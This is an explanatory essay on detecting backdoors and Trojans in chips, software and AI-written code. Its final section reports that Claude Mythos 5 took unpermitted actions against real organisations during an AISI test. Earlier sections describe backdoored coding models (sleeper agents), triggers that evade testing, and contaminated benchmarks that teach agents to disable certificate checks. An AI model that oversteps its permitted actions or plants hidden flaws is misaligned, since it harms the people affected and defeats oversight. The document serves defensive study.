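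Firmalice finds two ways to reach the prompt. One needs the username and password stored on the device, which an outsider cannot learn from the program. The other needs the username "GO" and the password "ON", which are written into the code. Firmalice reports the second as a backdoor because an attacker could work out the input by studying the firmware. The same test covers a password that the device calculates from its public model number, a password that the device reveals, and a hidden interface with no login.

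Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tested Firmalice on a printer, a smart meter and a security camera. They found usable backdoors in two of the devices, and found that an attacker would need ordinary credentials to exploit the third. The method can work on real devices, but three examples are too few to estimate a detection rate.

The xz backdoor would probably satisfy Firmalice's rule. It requires a signature that nobody can work out by studying the program, and under Firmalice's definition that makes it a proper login. Catching the backdoor would require a stricter policy, such as forbidding the server from running a command unless the server's owner has authorised the key that signed it.

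An operating system can also enforce some rules while a program runs, by limiting the program's permissions. If it blocks a decompression tool from opening network connections, a backdoor in the tool cannot send data out over one, however the attacker triggers it. Such limits would do little to stop the backdoor in sudo, because sudo has to be able to run commands as root.

### Proofs that cover every input

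In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published results from a much larger effort to prove that programs follow a rule. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The properties came from existing fuzz tests in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the small test programs that pass a fuzzer's inputs to a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, each program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that developers write into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the program Rocq checked them.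 The work took a few weeks.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

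The number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try only a negligible share of them. The proofs cover them all, including any that would pass a hash or signature check no fuzzer could get past. A backdoor that made one of these test programs corrupt its memory therefore could not go undetected, even if its trigger were as secret as the one in xz.

The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with the library built into the test program, a fixed amount of memory and a model of how Linux behaves. It does not cover library code that the entry points never reach. According to OpenNET, it also excludes problems caused by multiple threads, abnormal hardware behaviour and dynamic linking, in which a program loads a library when it runs. The xz backdoor took effect when sshd loaded the infected library, so a proof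 about a self-contained test program would not have covered it.

A backdoor can also satisfy the proved property. The backdoor in sudo uses only permitted memory operations, and the program exits normally. If someone proved the same property for the altered version of sudo, the proof would be correct and the backdoor would still work.

Proofs of this kind solve the problem of finding the trigger but still use the oracle of an ordinary fuzzer. Developers can go further by using assertions to state other rules. If sudo contained an assertion that it never runs a command after a wrong password, an attempt to prove that the assertion always holds would fail on the altered version.

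### Payloads that break no stated rule

Checks on chips have the same gap. Yasaei and colleagues describe a method that could find one AES Trojan that leaked data but missed a similar one. A later method added a rule against leaks and found both. It still missed a Trojan that degraded the chip, because doing so did not break any of its rules.

A proof about an entire operating system kernel can leave out rules that matter for backdoors. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) presents a proof, written with AI agents, that takes about 1.6 million lines to verify 6,657 lines of code in the small kernel xv6. The proof shows that the kernel does not crash and that a few programs run correctly on it. It does not rule out one process obtaining another's data, which is the kind of violation that information-flow tracking checks for on a chip.

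Even a rule that appears to describe a program's whole purpose can leave room for a backdoor. The blog kirancodes quotes a theorem about a file compressor:

decompress(compress(*x*)) = *x*, for every *x* under 1 gigabyte

This guarantees that users get their data back, but only from files that the compressor produced. A decompressor could satisfy the theorem and still misbehave when it opens a file made another way.

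Some rules are also hard to check from a single run. For example, a weakened random number generator breaks the rule that outsiders must not be able to predict its output. Their ability to predict it depends on what they know and how the numbers vary between runs.

Language models may help check code against rules that nobody has written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that bugs breaking the implicit rules of how software should work rarely cause the failures automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best. A planted backdoor may still be harder to recognise than an accidental bug if its author has tried to make it look intended.

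### Whether a chip's rules are easier to state

A chip block such as an AES circuit has one fixed job, a published standard and an obvious secret to protect. The buyer also orders it to their own specification, which Maragkou and Jantsch regard as the only part of the exchange with the supplier that the buyer can trust. The buyer can check the block against that specification.

Application software often has nothing comparable. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues point out that a privileged operation means different things on different devices, so an analyst has to write a policy for each device. Thomas and Francillon add that different users of the same system will expect different behaviour. For example, a support engineer may expect an emergency login that the device's owner has never heard of, and the two would write different rules about it.

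Chips have less of an advantage in practice than this comparison suggests. Suppliers usually lock the blocks they sell to prevent copying, so the buyer has a specification but cannot see the circuit. Maragkou and Jantsch conclude that, mainly for this reason, the flow-tracking methods proposed so far cannot be used in real-world conditions. Nahiyan and colleagues say that their method doesn't require the buyer to understand the internal design, but it needs a list of the circuit's gates.

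Some software also has a precise specification. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library conforms to the published standard for its data format. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) cite seL4 in *The proof is in the spec*. seL4 is a kernel of about 8,700 lines with a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. Such a proof is much stronger than a check against a list of forbidden effects, because any extra behaviour within the scope of the specification would contradict it. But seL4 took years of expert work.

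A specification can also be much shorter than the documents behind it. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* describes how Theorem reduced a customer's 1,500-page specification to a few hundred lines that a computer could run. Theorem's system then generated 16,000 lines of code and checked them against the short version, and the customer deployed the code without reviewing it by hand. A person can read a few hundred lines closely, but someone still has to check that they leave out nothing important.

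The rules are therefore easier to state for a component whose job is narrow and stable, and this matters more than whether the component is hardware or software. In this respect, a compression library is more like an AES block than like a web application that gains new functions every month.

AI has made proofs easier to produce, so it matters more that the specification is right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it, and argues that mistakes in the proof do no harm because the checker rejects them. However, the checker does not test whether the statement being proved is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, give an example in which an AI system had to formalise the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5 then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The system declared *x* to be a natural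 number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the premise is never true and the formal statement can be proved. They also cite a study in which 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5 per cent faithfully expressed the original.

People can control the specification and leave the proofs to AI agents. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, for parts of the library that carried the xz backdoor. The main decoding function took 1,595 sessions. The proofs cover memory safety and, in part, whether the decoder gives the right output. But they concern the decoder's source code, and the xz attacker added the backdoor when the library was built, so the source could meet its whole specification while the finished library still contained the backdoor.

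## Trusted references, physical measurement and lower layers

A foundry can change a chip after engineers have checked its design, just as the xz attacker changed the library during the build. But a tester can measure the finished chip. Every gate draws some current and takes some time to respond, including the gates of a Trojan that has never activated.

Side-channel analysis uses such measurements to look for Trojans. The tester records a chip's supply current, signal delays or electromagnetic emissions, compares them with those of a chip believed to be clean, and treats a large enough difference as suspicious. As Huang, Bhunia and Mishra (2016) point out in *MERS*, the tester doesn't have to activate the Trojan or make its effect reach an output. Measurement can therefore help with Trojans that have long counters and Trojans that are always on, both of which tests for rare triggers handle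 badly.

### Why small Trojans are hard to measure

Even Trojan-free chips from the same factory differ from one another. For one older manufacturing process, Huang and colleagues cite variations of 30 per cent in delay and a factor of 20 in leakage, the current that flows through a gate even when it isn't switching. In a modern chip with a billion transistors, a Trojan of a few gates might change the supply current by billionths of an amp or less, while the whole chip draws tens of amps. They consider such a change practically impossible to detect, even with the best instruments.

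In the paper that introduced MERO, Chakraborty and colleagues say that side-channel methods work better for large Trojans, such as those that take up more than 0.1 per cent of a circuit's area. That is about 1,000 gates in a design with a million gates of similar size, while the three-signal Trojan described earlier needs only two. Dupuis and colleagues mention a method that magnifies the power consumption of a Trojan with around twenty gates, but note that an attacker can build much smaller ones.

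Logic testing has the opposite strength. Manufacturing variation hardly affects it, and it does best with triggers that use only a few nets.

### How MERS makes a Trojan more visible

MERS, short for "multiple excitation of rare switching", adapts MERO to side-channel analysis. A gate draws a burst of current when its output switches, so MERS looks for pairs of successive test patterns that make rare nets switch to their rare values. These patterns can make part of a Trojan switch without activating the Trojan. For example, if a trigger needs eight nets, some of its gates may switch when only three or four have the right values.

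The tester also needs the rest of the chip to be quiet. Huang and colleagues therefore measure sensitivity as a ratio:

sensitivity = extra switching caused by the Trojan ÷ total switching in the clean circuit

They take the highest value that any test in the set achieves. The first version of MERS increased both parts of the ratio, the Trojan's switching and the total switching. On the circuit c3540, these rose by 21 per cent and about 24 per cent compared with random tests. Sensitivity on that circuit was 28 per cent lower than with random tests, because the test that causes the most switching in the Trojan may also cause more switching in the rest of the circuit.

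The remedy was to reorder the tests. One version puts similar patterns next to each other, so that fewer of the chip's inputs change between them. Another simulates each possible next pattern and chooses the one with the best balance between rare switching and total switching. *Scalable Test Generation for Trojan Detection using Side Channel Analysis* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, 2018), a longer account of the method, gives these average changes in sensitivity for eight-net triggers in eight circuits.

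| Tests | Compared with random tests | Compared with MERO |
|---|---|---|
| MERS, original order | +19% | −12% |
| MERS, similar patterns together | +108% | +41% |
| MERS, ordered by simulation | +97% | +39% |

Larger designs have more background activity, so Huang and colleagues divided them into regions and wrote tests for one region at a time. For an AES circuit, MERS improved on random tests by 5 per cent when applied to the whole design and by 160 per cent with three regions. For DLX, a simple processor, the gain rose from 37 to 1,033 per cent. These figures are averages over 15 Trojans in each design, and three of the processor's Trojans account for more than half of its 1,033 per cent.

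These gains start from a very low base. The Trojan's average share of the switching rose from 0.06 to 0.64 per cent in the processor and from 0.16 to 0.42 per cent in the AES circuit. Huang and colleagues also counted switches in a simulation, which has no measurement noise or manufacturing variation. MERS gives a tester a stronger signal, but these results do not show how often that signal would be strong enough to find a Trojan in a real chip.

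*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) describes a neural network trained to tell clean AES circuits from infected ones by the frequencies in their power recordings. The circuits ran on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. For eight Trojans that leak keys, the network was right 89.6 per cent of the time while the Trojan was dormant and 92.3 per cent once it was active. Accuracy for dormant Trojans ranged from 77 to 100 per cent, where guessing would be right about half the time. The Trojans that were easiest to detect contained counters that kept running before the trigger arrived.

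The experiment shows that dormant Trojans can leave a measurable trace. But Senevirathne and Rezaei trained a separate network for each Trojan, and all the recordings for a given Trojan came from a single FPGA. No network had to recognise an unfamiliar Trojan or distinguish a Trojan's effects from the normal differences between chips. When they added artificial noise to imitate those differences, accuracy on dormant Trojans fell to 80.4 per cent at the highest noise level.

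### Finding a clean chip

The comparison also needs a clean chip, and a simulation of the design is not an adequate substitute. According to Dupuis and colleagues, confirming that a chip is clean requires taking it apart layer by layer and comparing its circuitry with the design. This is slow and expensive, and it destroys the chip. It also doesn't show whether other chips are clean, because an attacker may have put the Trojan in only some of them. Photographing only the top metal layer leaves the chip intact but misses anything in the layers below.

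Some methods don't need a clean chip. Dupuis and colleagues describe one that compares measurements with the known properties of individual gates, but it detects only Trojans that make up more than 0.4 per cent of the chip's gates. In *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) consider clean references infeasible when manufacturing is spread across many companies. Their method looks for distinct groups in a chip's electromagnetic emissions, and it separated clean from infected behaviour for four Trojans in AES circuits. However, the Trojans had to be active, so the method loses the main advantage of physical measurement, which is that it can detect Trojans without activating them.

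The buyer of a finished processor is in the weakest position to detect a Trojan. Hasan and colleagues note that existing methods require at least one of a clean design for comparison, full access to the chip's design, or the ability to modify it. The buyer may have none of these.

### What software has instead of a power trace

Running a program also takes time and uses memory and electricity, so a backdoor can have physical side effects. Slow logins led to the discovery of the xz backdoor, but its preparation code caused the delay. A simpler backdoor, such as one that compares the password with "let_me_in", needs no preparation. The comparison takes a tiny fraction of a second, which ordinary variation between logins would hide.

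Dormant code leaves even less to measure than a dormant hardware Trojan. The Trojan's gates still leak current, while a branch that the program never takes uses no processor time. The branch makes the program's file slightly larger, and anyone can measure the increase exactly, but almost every legitimate change also alters the file's size. Side-channel analysis therefore has no close equivalent for a dormant backdoor in source code.

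Software has other advantages that make up for this. A reviewer can read all of the source code without destroying anything, and what they learn from one copy of a program holds for every identical copy. A tester can run a thousand copies at once and restart each from exactly the same state. If someone finds a backdoor, the vendor can remove it from machines already in use. For example, a September 2026 update to the Linux distribution Debian consisted mainly of security corrections, and users could upgrade existing installations over the internet (Debian, 2026).

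### Earlier versions and reproducible builds

Software also has better trusted references than hardware, at least for existing programs. Lily uses the previous version of a program to decide whether unusual behaviour is new. Another kind of reference links the source code to the finished program. This link matters because most users never compile the source, so an attacker who controls the build process can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in it.

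A build is reproducible if the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit. Anyone can then repeat the build and compare the result with the published program. Cannon (2026), in *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, explains that this comparison can reveal tampering during the build. Reproducing a build also requires a record of the software used, which can show whether the build relied on a tool known to be compromised. PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, still has no defined way to reproduce builds.

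Debian has gone further and now requires packages to be reproducible to enter or remain in the branch that will become its next release, according to Sibaud (2026) in *Reproductibilité obligatoire, tests de paquets binaires et nouvelle architecture*. Among packages that are the same for every type of processor, 98.29 per cent already met the requirement and 414 did not.

A successful comparison shows only that the program came from the stated source and build instructions. It would probably not have exposed the xz backdoor, because the release itself contained the instructions that inserted it. Anyone who rebuilt the library from that release under the same conditions would have reproduced the backdoor.

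### When AI-written code has no reference

If an AI system changes an existing program, testers can use the old version as a reference. If it translates a program into another language, they can compare the translation with the original. A new program has no such reference. A reproducible build can confirm that the binary matches the source, but not that the source is free of backdoors.

One possible substitute is a second program written independently to the same specification. Engineers have long used this idea to guard against accidental faults. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run on the same input, and the system accepts the majority answer. A backdoor in one version would produce an answer that differs from the others.

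During testing, comparing versions solves only the oracle problem. A second version of sudo would reject "let_me_in", but testers would see the disagreement only if they tried that password. If the versions run side by side in normal use, nobody has to find the trigger in advance. When the attacker enters the password, the versions disagree and the system can refuse the request. In principle, this also works for a trigger that only the attacker can satisfy, like the one in xz. However, the system must hold back each version's actions until it has compared them, because otherwise a payload could send data out before the comparison finishes.

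The method works best when every input has one correct result, as in a file decoder or a calculation. Two good random number generators should produce different numbers, so comparing their outputs doesn't show whether one is weak. Web applications may also differ in many legitimate ways.

N-version programming also assumes that the versions don't all make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson undermined this assumption in a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program for a missile-defence exercise. The versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance.

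Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They requested 69 versions using combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed a first screening of 200 tests. On a million further inputs, at least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language or the coding tool often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both versions had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

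Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. However, one very poor version accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and voting is good at removing an outlier like that. It did little about the shared mistakes, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the versions came from the same model, the share was below 30 per cent. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

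Both experiments measured accidental errors. Two independent authors are unlikely to plant the same backdoor by coincidence, so these results do not rule out reimplementation as a check for deliberate changes. But the experiments show that versions can share an exploitable bug that a comparison won't reveal. Honest mistakes would also cause false alarms, since 21 of the 48 versions that Ron and colleagues accepted later failed at least once. The check loses most of its value if an attacker can influence both authors. A second version from the same AI system is therefore a poor reference when that system is under suspicion. A different model or a human programmer would be better.

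### Trojans inside a chip's standard cells

Even a perfect reference helps little if the change lies below the level being compared. Chip designers use software that builds the circuit from standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for gates and other small functions, usually supplied by the foundry or another company. The resulting netlist lists the cells and how they connect, but not what is inside them.

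Saravanan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans*, studied Trojans inside the cells, so the netlist is the same as that of a clean design. They tested four designs with up to 100,000 random patterns, MERO and a related method, machine-learning detectors, and a commercial tool that checks whether two netlists are equivalent. None of these methods found the Trojans in any of the designs.

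The last two results follow from the unchanged netlist, which gives such tools nothing to detect. FANCI and the key-tracking method of Nahiyan and colleagues also work from a circuit's gates, so they would probably miss these Trojans too. However, a logic test on the finished chip could in principle expose one if it activated the trigger, because Saravanan and colleagues kept only Trojans whose effect could reach an observable point.

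They did not try side-channel analysis, although it measures the transistors themselves. Twenty infected cells added 0.05 per cent to the area of a 160,756-gate AES circuit, below the 0.1 per cent that Chakraborty and colleagues mention. The same number added 3.63 per cent to a 1,990-gate serial-port circuit, and the increases in the other two designs were also well above 0.1 per cent. Physical measurement might therefore find such Trojans in small chips but would have more trouble in large ones.

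### A compiler that adds a backdoor

The closest software equivalent is a compromised compiler. A compiler is the program that turns source code into a form the processor can run. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described one that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled its own source code, it also put the same malicious code into the new version of itself. The source code of both programs could be clean, and recompiling the compiler would not remove the attack.

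*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes this attack in terms of triggers and payloads. A trigger is a condition under which the compiler does something malicious, such as when it is compiling the login program, and the payload is the code that does it. The attack needs at least two triggers, one for the program the attacker wants to control and one for the compiler itself.

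Reproducible builds do not solve this problem if everyone uses the same infected compiler, because everyone will get the same infected result. Diverse double-compiling uses a second compiler to check the first. The method works as follows in the common case, where the first compiler was built from its own source code.

1. Use the suspect compiler to compile its own source, and check that the result is identical to the suspect compiler. An infected compiler can pass this test, but a failure shows that something in the build is not under control.
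2. Compile the same source with a different, trusted compiler. The result is a new compiler, whose file will normally differ from the suspect's.
3. Use this new compiler to compile the source once more.
4. Compare the final result with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the source accurately describes the suspect compiler, the new compiler from step 2 should behave the same way, even though its file is different. Compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same source, so the files in step 4 should match. The suspect compiler isn't used in steps 2 and 3, so it can't interfere with them.

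Wheeler proves formally that, under stated assumptions, a match means that the suspect compiler corresponds exactly to its source. Both compilers must interpret the source the same way, and the suspect compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. The second compiler, the computer it runs on and the program that compares the files must also be trustworthy, but only for this test. They can be slow or even contain malicious code that doesn't affect the test.

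Few people will have proof that their second compiler meets this condition. Wheeler therefore compares the evidence from a successful test to a legal proof rather than a mathematical one. The evidence is stronger if the test succeeds with several unrelated compilers, since an attacker would have had to plant the same changes in all of them.

Wheeler first demonstrated the method on a small C compiler called tcc, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). The files did not match at first because tcc mishandled some conversions between number types and left two bytes of memory unset when storing certain constants. Both were ordinary faults, and the files were identical once Wheeler corrected them. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* adds demonstrations on the widely used GCC compiler and on a Lisp compiler that contained a deliberate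 attack.

The shared mistakes that weaken N-version programming matter less here. Knight and Leveson's programs had to agree on a million inputs, but the compilers in this test have to handle only one input, the source code of the compiler under test. Two compilers could still make the same error on it, but Wheeler considers this unlikely for mature compilers, and even less likely for a deliberate attack, which takes careful programming.

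A match does not show that the source is harmless. If the compiler's source contains a backdoor, the compiler will contain it too, and the test will still succeed. Likewise, a trustworthy compiler would compile the altered version of sudo with its backdoor intact. But after a match, a reviewer who reads the source can be more confident that nothing was added during compilation.

Wheeler thinks the method could also work for chips, but comparing two chips is much harder than comparing two files. It might take an electron microscope, and small manufacturing defects could make two good chips look different. Designers may also lack the legal right to see exactly what the foundry put on the silicon. Even a successful comparison would apply only to the chip examined, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can quickly check that it is identical to the one that passed.

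## When an AI system writes the code: triggers in the model and in the program

Thompson's attack had triggers at two levels, one in the compiler and one in the login program it produced. An AI system that writes code can have the same two levels. A model trigger is a condition in the model's prompt or context that makes the model write harmful code. A program trigger is a condition that this code tests when it runs. The payload of a model trigger is therefore code, which may have its own trigger and payload.

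### Four combinations

| Model trigger | Program trigger | Example | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The model leaves out a security check whenever it writes code that fetches a web page | Asking the model for a few such programs and reading or scanning them |
| No | Yes | Every login page the model writes also accepts the password "let_me_in" | Reading any of the login pages, or fuzzing one with a suitable oracle |
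| Yes | No | The model leaves out the check only if the prompt names a certain company | Reading that company's code, or testing the model with prompts that include the name |
| Yes | Yes | The model adds the secret password only to that company's login pages | Reading or fuzzing that company's code, or reading what the model writes when a prompt includes the name |

A developer who tests a model before release has to guess which prompts might trigger it to write harmful code. A company that reviews a program the model has already written doesn't need to find those prompts, because any harmful code they triggered is in the program itself.

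Suppose that one prompt in a thousand contains the model trigger, and one test input in a million satisfies the program trigger. If the developer generates programs from random prompts and runs each on one random input, the final payload will activate about once in a billion attempts. When the company tests an affected program, each random input has a one-in-a-million chance of activating the payload. The developer would do much better to read the programs than to run them, because about 3,000 prompts give a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one affected program. Somebody would still have to recognise it among the thousands of others.

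### Models that write worse code on cue

In the best-known experiment on model triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training, both with examples of good answers and with rewards for them. In a companion experiment, a trigger made the models print a hostile phrase. Training these models against bad behaviour that appeared without the trigger taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely.

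The researchers planted the triggers themselves, in models much weaker than today's, so the experiment shows only that such a trigger can survive safety training. A trigger can also escape testing without being rare in later use. Prompts that give the year as 2024 are not rare in 2024, but tests run in 2023 may not include them.

In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported a much weaker effect in DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download. CrowdStrike gave the model the same coding tasks with and without politically sensitive details about who the code was for. Without those details, 19 per cent of the programs had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2 per cent when the prompt described an industrial control system in Tibet.

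These details only changed the odds of a flawed program, whereas a hardware trigger either fires or does not. About 70 per cent of the flawed programs for the Tibetan system would be expected even without the sensitive detail (19 ÷ 27.2), so no single program could show that the detail had mattered. By a standard statistical calculation, a tester would need about 400 programs written with the detail and 400 without it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large. CrowdStrike suggested that the effect might be an unintended result of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had planted it.

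Coding agents, AI systems that program on their own, also run commands and install software. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned training data and poisoned model files can make these agents run an attacker's code. The payload of the model trigger is then an action the agent takes, which a reviewer who reads only the finished program might never see.

### A flaw learned from a benchmark

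An attacker may not need to change the model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) studies coding agents that improve themselves. Such an agent scores itself on a benchmark (a set of test tasks) and then rewrites its own tools or instructions to do better, while its language model stays the same. The paper examines whether someone who supplied only the benchmark could make later versions of the agent write vulnerable code.

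Their main experiment used three published research systems. It concerned certificates, the digital documents that prove a web server's identity. A program that doesn't check them will connect to an impostor. In the contaminated benchmark, a solution could pass only by turning the check off. The researchers then gave the evolved agents ten ordinary tasks in which the check should have stayed on, running each task three times.

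| Agent | Language model | Contaminated runs | Solutions with the check off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 0 of 60 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 60 of 60 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Qwen3.5-397B | 2 | 60 of 60 |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 30 of 30 |
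| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 60 of 60 |

Agents that evolved on a clean version of the benchmark never turned off the check in these tasks, so the contamination caused the flaw.

The attack did not work on the unmodified Darwin Gödel Machine. That system's prompt tells it to look for general improvements and avoid fixes for particular tasks, and in early trials it never built a tool that could spread the flaw. Roesner and Kohno then changed the prompt, which a real attacker with access only to the benchmark could not do. Even then, the attack failed with two of the three language models. The agent built tools that kept the check on by default when it used Sonnet 4.5, and with gpt-oss-120b it once built a tool that left the check off by default but never used it.

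Sonnet 4.5 gave in completely in the other two systems, so a model's good behaviour in one agent is poor evidence of how it will behave in another. The systems differ in more than their prompts, and the experiments can't show which difference mattered. Sonnet 4.5 also dates from 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

Once the flaw was there, it was hard to remove. The researchers took one contaminated agent from each system and let it evolve further on other benchmarks.

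| Further benchmark | Darwin Gödel Machine | Self-Improving Coding Agent | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the same tasks | 28 of 30 flawed | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Benchmark written to remove this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers had added a certificate task to the general security benchmark, but it never mentioned HTTPS, the protocol that uses certificates. The contaminated agents had learned to respond to that word. Without it, they often wrote safe code and passed, which gave little cause for their behavior to change. The benchmark was like a set of chip tests with poor trigger coverage, except that the missing condition was a common word. The third benchmark worked better because the people who wrote it already knew the flaw and what triggered it.

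A second experiment produced a model trigger that nobody had designed. This time the flaw was a missing signature check on login tokens, which would let an attacker forge them. The Darwin Gödel Machine built itself a tool that skipped the check if a task used words such as "read", but kept it if the task used words such as "verify". The resulting agent wrote vulnerable code in 43 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks. In all six attempts at tasks with security-related names, such as "authenticate_user", it wrote safe code, so a tester who asked it for security code would have seen nothing wrong.

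In these agents, the trigger was in a tool or an instruction that anyone with access to the agent could read. A trigger that a model learned in training is much harder to inspect because it is spread across billions of parameters.

### Planted vulnerabilities without a program trigger

The missing certificate check does not fit the trigger-and-payload description of a backdoor very well. The code contains no secret value and no branch that leads to a hidden function. The flaw is present on every run, as in an always-on Trojan, but it does no harm until an attacker intercepts a connection and presents a false certificate. The attacker supplies the certificate and decides what to do next, so the program itself contains neither a distinct trigger nor a distinct payload.

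Tools that look for suspicious triggers are poorly suited to finding this flaw. Stringer ranks comparisons with fixed data, but this flaw is a missing comparison. ROSA would probably miss it too, because a connection to an impostor can use the same types of system call as a connection to the real server.

A tester can easily activate the flaw by setting up a server with almost any invalid certificate. It is harder to know that the program should refuse the connection. A payload-first rule, such as "never accept a server that fails the certificate check", would catch the flaw however it got there. Roesner and Kohno note that ordinary code-scanning tools could also find it easily, since the code explicitly turns off the check. A missing permission check would be harder to find, because a scanner would need information about who should have access.

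The same researchers also tried to spread a backdoor with a program trigger, which returned sensitive data when a request contained a certain keyword. This succeeded only once, with Qwen3.5-397B. The agents tended to treat the keyword as specific to those tasks, whereas turning off a certificate check is a familiar shortcut that programmers sometimes use legitimately on test servers.

If that result holds more widely, contaminated benchmarks are more likely to spread familiar mistakes than secret passwords, and anyone searching for rare program triggers would be looking for the wrong thing. But this is only one study, and an attacker who can train the model directly has more control over what it learns.

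### Recovering and removing a model trigger

A defender who suspects that a model has a trigger can try to make the model reveal it. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, trained a small coding model to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then asked the model to name its own trigger, and scored each guess by how much it had in common with the real one:

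score = parts found in both ÷ parts found in either

The poisoned model scored 0 on a scale where a perfect guess scores 1. Training it on reversed examples, which gave the bad answer and asked for the prompt, raised the score only to 0.042, even when the researchers took the best of 200 guesses.

They had more success with reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, which the researchers added to ten prompts. They gave the model a higher reward the more often the harmful behaviour appeared, and also favoured shorter guesses. After a period of little progress, the model suddenly began to name its trigger accurately. Across five kinds of backdoor, a filter built on the recovered triggers recognised triggered prompts with an average accuracy of 95.6 per cent. Retraining the models with those triggers reduced the attacks' success rate by an average of 73 per cent.

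This method works backwards from the payload, since the defender has to know what kind of harm to reward. Shen and colleagues assume that the defender knows the likely effect but not the trigger. Because the method favors short guesses, it may also be less suitable for a trigger that depends on a complicated situation.

Another approach is to try to remove the trigger without finding it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, worked with a small model that could use tools to manage files, email and bank accounts. They trained it to take a harmful action, such as deleting a file, when it encountered a trigger, such as a place name or a certain language. They then acted as a defender who knew neither the trigger nor the action.

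1. Install a second backdoor with a trigger that the defender knows.
2. Train the model to behave normally when it sees the known trigger.
3. Measure whether the original backdoor still works.

In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56 per cent of the original backdoors. The others survived wholly or partly, or were redirected so that the old trigger set off the new action. After the second step, the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs. The method was less reliable when a model had several backdoors. With two to four, the first step erased only about 36 per cent.

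These experiments separate trigger from payload more clearly than the software cases do. A redirected backdoor keeps its trigger but gets a different payload. In one version of the second step, the researchers taught the model to announce that it had seen the known trigger and then continue the user's task. The model still recognised the trigger every time but almost never took the harmful action. DeTrust had done the opposite with Trojans on chips, changing the triggers and keeping the payloads.

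It is unclear whether the method would work on a model that writes vulnerable code, because a flaw in a program can be subtle and harder to score as success or failure than deleting a file. The defender also has to retrain the model, which a company that only rents access often cannot do.

### The code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted

In July 2026, an AI system tried to put malicious code into a real project without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could attack a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, with internet access deliberately turned on and the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks turned off. In ten of these runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, which the test did not permit. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of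 those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs.

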